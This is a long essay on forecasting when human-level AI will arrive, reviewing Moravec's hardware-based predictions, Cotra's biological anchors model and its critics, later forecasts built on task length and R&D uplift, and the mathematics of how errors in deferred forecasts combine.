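An earlier prediction based on computer power had also failed. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make machines with reptile-like senses and movement possible. The increase came on time, but in 1999 he was still waiting for such a machine. He now expected it by 2010, as a robot with 5,000 MIPS that could do almost any simple chore. Ordinary computers passed that speed well before 2010, yet nobody was selling such a robot. Moravec had written that his assumption would be wrong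 if robots still lacked some skill after their computers matched the whole brain of the animal or person that had it. A few years' delay doesn't prove the assumption wrong, but it does show that robots' abilities could lag behind computer power for much longer than he allowed.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the best evidence in his favour. Researchers knew the basic method in the 1980s, but the results were modest until they had faster chips and more data. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, was trained on two gaming graphics cards. Our World in Data reports that much of AI's recent improvement has come from simply scaling up existing systems. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that computing power deserves the most attention from forecasters because it has grown by many orders of magnitude,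 and the number of people working on AI by only a few.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a constant number of researchers can produce a steady stream of better algorithms. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let a chatbot like ELIZA compete with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Surely no amount would, since ELIZA only follows rules that its programmer wrote. Mark Xu, another commentator, suggested that more computing power improves each algorithm only up to a point, and that new algorithms help mainly by moving that point further out.

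Computer chess shows why it is hard to settle whether hardware or software mattered more. Christiano described a comparison between the program that won the 1995 computer championship and a modern one. With modern software, a competitor could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's computing costs by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important for winning in 1995. But software looks more important for playing at the 2015 level, because the old programs can hardly reach that level however fast the computer is.

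Prices also suggest that software played an important role. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of getting a given test score from a language model fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's hardware trend alone would cut the price by only about a third each year. More efficient models and competition between sellers presumably explain most of the rest. But these figures measure the cost of repeating what an AI can already do, and hardware may matter more for doing it the first time.

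AI needed some of the new insights that Armstrong and Sotala said hardware forecasts tend to leave out. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and nobody could have predicted that year from computer prices. But Armstrong and Sotala also allowed that insight would be easier to predict if any of several ideas could lead to AI. Something like this may have happened, because cheap computers let thousands of researchers try ideas that Moravec couldn't afford to test in 1978, which made it more likely that somebody would find one that worked. I therefore think hardware made the discoveries possible and probably hastened them, but did not fix their date.

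Moravec's forecasts of AI itself have a mixed record. His 1978 forecast was wrong by decades. His forecast of "around 2020" was at least six years too early on a strict definition of human-level AI, but roughly right if you count the first large language models. His 2040 forecast is still open. It is for a freely moving robot with a person's intellectual abilities, which is more than today's models offer. He expected robots to progress as animals evolved, from lizard to mouse to monkey to human, and to master the physical world before they could reason like people. Instead, AI was doing research-level mathematics before anyone could buy a robot that reliably tidied a house.

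## How have forecasts based on training compute fared?

Moravec tried to predict when there would be a computer that could run an AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead tried to predict when a training run would produce one. Her report became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. It forecast transformative AI, which she pictured as a model that could do almost everything people do in remote jobs, especially scientific research, so her standard was close to human-level AI.

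### How the biological anchors model works

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how many operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several candidate figures from biology. She called these figures biological anchors, but in this report's terms they are thresholds, and the anchor technology is an affordable training run.

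| Threshold | What it is based on | Operations, roughly | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Network, short lessons | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting seconds to minutes | 10³¹–10³⁴ | 20% |
| Network, medium lessons | The same, with examples lasting minutes to days | 10³⁴–10³⁷ | 30% |
| Network, long lessons | The same, with examples lasting weeks to decades | 10³⁷–10⁴⁰ | 15% |
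| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the figures above are far too low | More | 10% |

Cotra's forecast gives most weight to estimates based on a brain-sized network. She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and allowed ten times that for an artificial network. Judging by how much data smaller networks had needed, one of this size would need something like 10¹⁵ examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ operations. But a network learning to plan a project may get no feedback on its plan for days. If each example lasts a million seconds, or about twelve days, training takes a million times as much computation.

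For evolution, she counted only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. About 10²¹ worms, each doing 10⁴ operations per second for about a billion years, come to roughly 10⁴¹ operations. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, the last row of the table covers the possibility that every biological comparison greatly underestimates the computation needed.

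Half of the total probability fell below about 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 3×10²³, so the gap was more than eleven orders of magnitude. Cotra then projected how quickly developers would close it. She assumed that

- the price of computing would halve every two and a half years;
- the most anybody would spend on one training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP; and
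- better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

The first two assumptions give the largest affordable training run in each year. The third converts it into effective compute, the amount of computation needed to achieve the same result with 2020 methods. The chance that somebody can afford to train transformative AI by a given year is the share of the threshold distribution below that year's effective compute. For example, the chance is about 50% in the year effective compute reaches 10³⁵.

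The model gave about a 5% chance that somebody could pay for the training run by 2028, a 9% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Cotra's range for when this would become possible was 2036 to 2100. The model added no time for organising the run.

### Why Cotra moved her date

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought AI would transform the world once it could do most of the work of AI research, whereas she had previously assumed it would need to do science in general. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist on their own, they would need only one year once they had AI developers that sped up the field tenfold.

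The lower bar also made it more plausible that short training examples would be enough. Cotra had given weight to long ones because she thought a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that training this ability would take many long examples. An AI that mainly writes and tests code for AI research can do without that ability. She therefore added a threshold based on a scaled-up GPT-3, which could be smaller than a brain. AI had also improved faster than forecasters predicted on some tests, including one of competition mathematics.

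Some of Cotra's changes moved her forecast later. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been training language models on too little data for their size. Cotra had set the size of her network by comparing it with the brain, so more data meant more computation and a later date. A reader objected that developers could still train models the old way, so a more efficient method could only bring AI closer. They disagreed because Cotra held the network's size constant, while the reader held its performance constant. The reader's choice seems better, because people want an AI that performs well and don't care whether it is as large as a brain.

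Cotra now gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability therefore rises by nearly 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. She explained that spending on training was rising quickly from a low level and couldn't do so forever, and that progress would slow if the boom ended without producing transformative AI. Readers accepted this but doubted that anyone could know the slowdown would start around 2040.

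### Letting AI speed up its own development

In Cotra's model, the price of computing and the quality of algorithms improve at rates she chose in advance, however capable AI has become. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI speeds up this progress. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of research tasks. It helps people find better algorithms and design cheaper chips, which increases effective compute further. Investors also spend more as AI becomes more useful. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

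The strength of the feedback depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest of the work. In July, METR (2026) worked through an example using a figure of eight times as much code from Anthropic's researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula implies that their total output rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level (8 to the power of one half). Every formula METR tried gave more than a doubling, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before 2025.

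### Can the brain tell us how much computing AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. In the 2021 essay that also attacked Moravec, he pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts. Nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy in very different ways. They also use operations very differently, so he saw no reason to expect AI when computers can perform as many operations as the brain.

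He thought the computation AI needs depends on the method, and could range from what a modest computer provides, if the method is good enough, to more than any affordable computer could provide. Nobody can know how much computation a method will need before researchers discover it, and a weighted average of irrelevant figures is still irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, he argued that if existing methods could succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so he didn't conclude that AI was further away.

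Carl Shulman replied to this essay by arguing that forecasters should watch computing power above all, because it has grown the most. He cited several kinds of evidence that let forecasters separate the effects of hardware from those of researchers, such as experiments that run old software on new hardware and the sudden arrival of graphics chips that researchers could program for other work. He thought most of this evidence showed that hardware had contributed more than software.

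That is a good argument for tracking computing power, but it doesn't show that the brain provides the right threshold. Vanessa Kosoy argued that a brain-sized network trained with modern algorithms might not perform like a brain, and that the computing power future algorithms need might grow with size in a completely different way. Defenders answered that the ratio between a brain's operations and an AI's is just one more uncertain quantity, which forecasters can represent with a probability distribution. Paul Christiano, who thought forecasts of this kind had done fairly well compared with the alternatives, asked what Yudkowsky would use instead.

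In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful. Someone who assumes AI is centuries away can learn from it that even a very wasteful way of training AI might become affordable this century.

Other critics accepted the approach but doubted the numbers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that, despite the model's detail, its result depended on one or two assumptions, mainly that Moore's law would continue. He added that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress deserved little trust. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had entered the main trends as single numbers, which made the model overconfident. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than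 she assumed.

### How the assumptions turned out

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reports his results, which imply the following yearly growth:

| Input | Assumed growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
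| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's forecast of computing power was close. She was nearly right about spending and hardware prices, and so foresaw the enormous investment in data centres. Most of the difference in the first row arose because developers also began to train each model for longer, which she had left out. Growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3 to the end of 2026 would bring the largest training runs to about 10²⁷ operations. Rough estimates based on Anthropic's supply of chips put its Mythos model, released in 2026, at about that level.

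Cotra did much worse on algorithms, which account for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow, well-defined task, so she chose a slower rate.

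Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it explains only about a third of the error in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Halving the computation needed every 16 months is a gain of 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while frontier models had much more room to improve. The 3.0 figure is also uncertain, since some estimates of how quickly developers cut the computation needed to repeat an existing result are above tenfold a year.

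These errors compound. Over the six and a half years from GPT-3 to the end of 2026, the assumed rates would have multiplied effective compute by about 4,000, but the actual rates multiplied it by about 5 million, to roughly 10³⁰ operations in 2020 terms. If the same growth continues, effective compute will reach Cotra's median threshold of 10³⁵ in about 2031. Correcting the growth rates alone therefore makes her date about twenty years earlier. When Crox put the same data into Davidson's model, he got 2030.

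The threshold may also have been wrong. It may have been too high, but we can't say until human-level AI exists. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, it will have taken about 5×10³¹ operations in 2020 terms, around 2,000 times less than Cotra's median. Astral Codex Ten is less critical of the thresholds. It argues that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and that few human projects take years, so lessons of hours to days are the most plausible, and these fall near the middle of her range.

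But an AI can learn to do long tasks mostly from short lessons. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next word or part of a word, which is a very short lesson. Developers then add practice on longer tasks, and the resulting models can do work that takes people hours. This suggests that Cotra should have given more weight to short lessons, as she later did. The lowest threshold, the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime, proved too low, since the largest training runs passed it by 2023 without producing human-level AI.

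Yudkowsky's critique also has a mixed record. He expected researchers to need a new method, and none has appeared, at least not as a break with deep learning. Developers have made bigger and better versions of the same kind of network, and their progress has been steady enough to measure. The largest change since 2020 has been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but according to Astral Codex Ten they don't amount to the breakthrough he had in mind. He was right, however, that AI would probably come sooner than the 2050s. A weaker version of his central point also holds, because Cotra forecast the supply of computing power well but made her largest error in estimating how quickly better methods would reduce the amount needed.

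Cotra's model also did not narrow the answer down much. Some people who put their own numbers into its spreadsheet in the early 2020s got a median of about 2030. Critics took this to mean that the model could produce almost any date its user already believed. But the model did show which numbers the date depended on, and people could check those numbers within five years.

On Karnofsky's reading, the model has done better as an upper bound than as a lower bound. If human-level AI arrives by 2031, it will come before the start of Cotra's range. The chance of that was about one in ten under the model, so it would be a poor result but not an absurd one.

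By the scoring used for the other forecasts, the anchor, a large training run, is ahead of schedule, and the predicted date for AI is still open but probably too late. The predicted route has been right so far, because large training runs, unlike the assembler and the brain scanner, did produce the AI whose arrival forecasters were trying to predict.

### What forecasters use now

Since 2025 most detailed forecasts have based their thresholds on AI's own results rather than on the brain. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a leading company automates programming and then AI research in 2027. Two versions of the group's model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that programs better than any person. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected 2030 because he thought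 the model was probably missing something.

The group later built the AI Futures Model to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI good enough at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. The first version started from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A forecaster guessed the task length at which an AI would count as an automated coder, and the model used the past relationship between task length and effective compute to estimate the effective compute required. It then used trends in computing power and algorithms to predict the year when that level would be reached.

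This is still a deferred forecast, but its link is based on measurements of AI instead of a comparison with the brain. The threshold remains a guess, and in its 2026 update the group said it was unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any length would. Forecasters also disagree about whether task lengths will keep doubling at a steady pace or start doubling faster, which can change the predicted date a great deal.

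The group therefore now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's version goes like this:

1. In mid-2026, AI makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, so uplift minus one is 1.
2. Uplift minus one doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus one has to reach 19.
4. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives the first half of 2028.

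The full model still includes effective compute, so building data centres more slowly would delay the date. But the group warns that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines what an AI can do "seems increasingly fraught". It also tried a third method, based on the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he supplied the guesses for each method, and the group admits that its members may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views.

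The group has also graded its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. By mid-2026, progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Forecasts that extrapolate only task length don't need an anchor technology, but they have also been wrong. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete 50% of the time would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks of human work around the start of 2028. By late 2026, METR's measurements showed it doubling every four months.

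Even forecasters who rely on AI's own results have to decide how long the trend can last, which depends on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could do training runs of about 2×10²⁹ operations by 2030, with electricity and the supply of chips as the tightest limits. Developers are also limited by how much they can spend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. This revenue buys more computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue. After 2030, though, further growth at this pace would cost trillions of dollars. Many forecasters therefore expect AI either within a few years or much later, for the same reason that Cotra's yearly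 chances fell after 2040.

Governments could also end the trend. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so computing power is one of the easier inputs to restrict. Cotra's report didn't model outside events that would halt AI research. The AI Futures Project now says that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

### Is computing power still setting the pace?

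Training compute is a good anchor only if AI's abilities keep improving in step with it. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capabilities, and found that the best score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in the size of the largest training runs did not speed up similarly. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. However, Epoch AI found no acceleration on a set of machine-learning problems that models get only five attempts to solve, without outside tools. Developers hadn't concentrated on that kind of problem, so some of the acceleration may be limited to the skills they trained for.

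Anthropic's progress may since have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at the company, including internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

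METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, AI's help with research is the feedback that Davidson added to Cotra's model, and a forecaster who only extends the trend in training compute will expect AI later than it arrives.

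Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training runs aren't the only use of chips in AI research, because researchers also need them to test ideas. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples research labour and the number of chips for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If the company also triples its research compute, progress speeds up threefold. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His argument concerns research compute, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute. But he and METR partly disagree about how to assign credit, since a company that buys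 more chips because AI has made experiments easier is responding to AI.

Google reported no comparable speed-up. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research but that people remained involved.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in their quality and in how quickly Google had released them (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). This sounds quite different from the October report, but he may have been describing later work, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. AI could also be doing a lot of useful work without yet making the whole process faster. The October report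 deserves more weight on overall speed because it addressed that question directly, while the interview gave no measurement.

The two companies may differ. METR found that even at Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders have little chance of working out how much of the speed-up comes from AI and how much from chips, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, the factor that contributed most to the error in Cotra's forecast.

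## What does adding a second technology do to the error of an AI date?

Correcting Cotra's growth rates makes her AI date about twenty years earlier, even though she was nearly right about computing power. A mistake in one part of a forecast moves the AI date by an amount that depends on how the parts combine. We can calculate that amount with fairly simple mathematics.

### How the two errors combine

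A deferred forecast adds a lag to an anchor date, so

error in the AI date = error in the anchor date + error in the lag

If forecasters tend to expect the anchor ten years too early and underestimate the lag by five years, their AI dates will be fifteen years too early on average. If they overestimate the lag by five years instead, the two biases partly cancel, and their AI dates will be only five years too early on average.

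Random errors also partly cancel, because a forecaster who is unlucky with the anchor may be lucky with the lag. The usual measure of their size is the standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation. For a sum, the rule is

variance of the AI date = variance of the anchor date + variance of the lag + 2 × covariance

Here a variance is a standard deviation squared, and the covariance is the correlation between the two errors multiplied by both standard deviations.

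Take again the forecaster who in 2000 expected a brain scanner in 2020 and AI ten years later. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 years for her scanner date and 8 years for her estimate of the lag between the scanner and AI.

| Correlation between the errors | Variance of the AI date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100 + 64 − 80 = 84 | 9.2 years |
| 0 | 100 + 64 = 164 | 12.8 years |
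| 0.5 | 100 + 64 + 80 = 244 | 15.6 years |

The correlation would be negative if a late scanner gave engineers more time to prepare, so that they needed less time afterwards. It would be positive if a funding cut slowed both jobs, or if the forecaster was too optimistic about brains, since somebody who underestimates how hard brains are to scan will probably also underestimate how hard the scans are to use. A positive correlation seems more likely in most cases, because one person usually makes both estimates.

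The correlation also determines how she should revise her AI date if the scanner arrives ten years late. With independent errors, she moves AI from 2030 to 2040. With a correlation of 0.5, the delay also lengthens the expected lag by 0.5 × 8/10 × 10 = 4 years, so she moves AI to 2044. With a correlation of −0.5, she moves it only to 2036. In every case she is now less uncertain, because she knows when the scanner arrived. With independent errors, the standard deviation falls from 12.8 years to 8.

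### When is a deferred forecast better than a direct one?

Basing an AI forecast on a scanner's arrival doesn't make the date of AI any less certain. If AI depends on the scanner, a delay to the scanner will also make a forecast that didn't consider it wrong. Forecasting from the scanner is better only if people can estimate its arrival date and the lag from then to AI well enough to make up for having two estimates that could be wrong instead of one.

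A fair comparison has to include bias, so we can use the average squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose a direct guess at the AI date has no bias and a standard deviation of 15 years, which makes its average squared error 225. The scanner forecast is more accurate, at 164, if its errors are independent and unbiased. It is less accurate than the direct guess if its errors have a correlation of 0.5, which raises the figure to 244, or if they are independent but the forecaster's dates are eight years too early on average, which raises it to 164 + 64 = 228.

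If the two errors are independent, their sum has a larger standard deviation than either one. If the lag has a standard deviation of 8 years, the anchor's standard deviation must be below 12.7 years for the deferred forecast to beat this direct guess. That rules out anchors like the nanocomputer, for which the *Wired* panel's dates spanned 90 years.

A deferred forecast can still help when it is worse than a direct one, because a forecaster can average the two. Suppose the errors of the scanner forecast and the direct guess have standard deviations of 12.8 and 15 years. If the errors are independent, the error of the best weighted average has a standard deviation of 9.7 years. If they have a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation rises to 11.9 years. The second figure is more realistic when the same person makes both forecasts.

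### How far does a wrong threshold move the date?

Moravec and Cotra both found their dates by extrapolating computing power up to a threshold. Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's last step as "a matter of simple division":

years to wait = orders of magnitude still to go ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

If the threshold is wrong, then

error in years = error in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

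A quantity that doubles every two years gains about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. If the forecaster sets the threshold a hundred times (two orders of magnitude) too low, the date will be 2 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 13 years too early. A quantity that grows 4.5-fold a year gains about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, so the same mistake makes the date only about 3 years too early. Moravec's tenfold change of threshold mattered a lot because he was extrapolating a fairly slow trend.

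Cotra's thresholds ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations, or seventeen orders of magnitude. Computing power that doubled every two years would take 113 years to cross that range. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the crossing would take about 17 years. So a forecaster who has very little idea how much computation AI needs can still give a useful range of dates, if the growth continues.

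Growth in computing power will probably slow before long. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which growth slows gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. A tenfold increase takes 2.4 years at the first rate and more than 10 years at the last.

A slowdown makes the errors lopsided. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until the start of 2030, then doubles only every two years, and a forecaster expects compute to reach the threshold for AI just as the slowdown begins. If the true threshold is ten times lower, AI arrives one year early, in 2029. If it is ten times higher, AI arrives more than six years late, in 2036. The range around an AI date should therefore usually extend further after the date than before it.

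AI may also arrive gradually as computing power grows. METR's model replaces a sharp threshold with a curve showing what share of AI research tasks a machine can do at each level of effective compute. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on how steep the curve is. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 such multiplications, so the increase needed on the flattest curve is more than five orders of magnitude larger than on the steepest. METR's starting growth rates, 2.6-fold a year for computing power and 5-fold for software, make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. At that pace, the uncertainty about the curve amounts to about five years.

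### Errors in the growth rate

If growth is steady, a given error in the threshold shifts the predicted date by the same number of years however far away the threshold is, but an error in the growth rate shifts it more the further the forecaster extrapolates. A threshold two orders of magnitude away takes 13 years to reach at a doubling every two years and 10 years at a doubling every 18 months. A threshold ten orders away takes 66 and 50 years, so the same disagreement about growth changes the date by 16 years instead of 3.

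Starting from GPT-3, effective compute would reach Cotra's median threshold in about 21 years at the growth rate she assumed for the early 2020s, but in 11 at the actual rate. (Her published date was later than 21 years because she expected growth to slow down.)

Anyone can check a growth rate after a few years and correct the date, but it is much harder to check whether growth is speeding up. Suppose a measure of AI has to double twenty more times, and the next doubling takes five months.

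| Each later doubling takes | First three doublings | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 14 months | 3.7 years |
| The same time | 15 months | 8.3 years |
| 10% more time than the one before | 17 months | 24 years |

The final dates on the three curves differ by two decades. But after more than a year of data, the curves are only a few months apart, and test results are too noisy to separate them reliably.

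Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's model, found the same weakness in the AI Futures Model. One of its 33 parameters controls whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, and changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought task length was too poorly defined to determine this parameter's value. His own model has eight parameters, and this isn't one of them. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

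Kwa didn't know how much research depends on labour and how much on computing power, but varying this changed his date only modestly, because both were growing quickly. The speed of automation and the rate at which software improvements become harder to find mattered most, but the median fell after 2036 only when he made both unfavourable. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That is a large exception, since a model that takes the growth of computing power as given can't be used to predict whether that growth will stop.

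### What if AI depends on several technologies?

If AI needs several technologies, it can't arrive before the last of them, but if any one would be enough, the first determines its date. In both cases, forecasting from the average date of each technology will give the wrong date for AI.

Suppose two technologies each have an expected date of 2030, with a standard deviation of 10 years and independent errors that follow a bell curve. The expected date of the later one is about 2035.6, and that of the earlier one is about 2024.4. Both differ from 2030 by 5.6 years, which is the standard deviation divided by √π. The dates shift because each technology has an even chance of arriving by 2030, so the chance that both do is one in four, and the chance that at least one does is three in four.

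| Independent technologies, each expected in 2030 | AI needs all of them | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 2 | 2035.6 | 2024.4 |
| 3 | 2038.5 | 2021.5 |
| 10 | 2045.4 | 2014.6 |

The effect is smaller when the dates are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected dates for two technologies are 2034 and 2026. This matters especially for alternative routes, because many of them depend on cheap computing and would be late together.

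A technology can delay AI even if people expect it to arrive well before the others. If AI needs one technology expected in 2030 and another expected in 2040, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the expected date for having both is 2042. A forecaster who considered only the later technology would predict a date two years too early.

In Sandberg's model of brain emulation, the requirement that is met last depends on the data used for computer prices. Hardware came last in most runs of his main version, but with older price data, neuroscience came last in 51% of the successful runs and hardware in only 32%. The median date moved by only five years. Two versions of a model can therefore give similar dates even when different delays would change them. Sandberg also suggested linking scanning and neuroscience in the model, since progress in each would probably speed up the other.

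### The cost of ignoring other routes

Suppose a forecaster gives the anchor a 60% chance of arriving by some year. She thinks AI has a 50% chance of existing by then if the anchor arrives, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives 30%, but that is only the chance that both exist. The chance of AI is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46

or 46%. People who discuss only the anchor leave out 16 percentage points, about a third of the total.

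With the same figures, her estimate rises from 46% to 50% if the anchor arrives in time and falls to 40% if it doesn't. Even an important technology can provide very little information about AI when used as an anchor.

Splitting a probability up like this can also reduce random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general formula for the random error of such estimates and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. Suppose each of the three probabilities has an independent random error of 10 percentage points. The error in the anchor's probability shifts the total by only 1 point, because AI is only 10 points more likely with the anchor than without it. The other two errors are weighted by 0.6 and 0.4 and partly cancel. The error in the total is about 7 points, compared with 10 points for a direct estimate that is as inaccurate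 as each of the three probabilities.

Suppose instead that AI has a 90% chance with the anchor and a 10% chance without it. A mistake about the anchor now matters eight times as much, and the error in the total rises to about 11 points. Splitting the question up therefore helps least when AI depends heavily on the anchor, and people who make deferred forecasts usually believe that it does.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

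Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of dividing an event into so many doubtful steps that it looks almost impossible. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later wiki article.

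Yudkowsky thought that people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes:

- They estimate each step on its own, when they should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the same result.
- They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every extra step makes the product smaller.

A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. A strong candidate passes all six stages 53% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so before the contest his chance of passing all six is about 27%. Multiplying his overall 50% chance at each of the six stages gives only 1.6%. If he passes the first four, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 81%.

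*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates people's reluctance to assign probabilities near 100% with a claim that is 90% likely to be true. If somebody divides it into two dozen smaller claims and gives each one 95%, the product is only 29%. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each one 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had left out other routes because he thought they were extremely unlikely. He accepted that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after a series of surprises. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together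 they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he didn't think two examples showed that the method was bad in general. He argued that listing the steps makes people think about each one and helps them avoid underestimating how long a plan will take, which is a common mistake.

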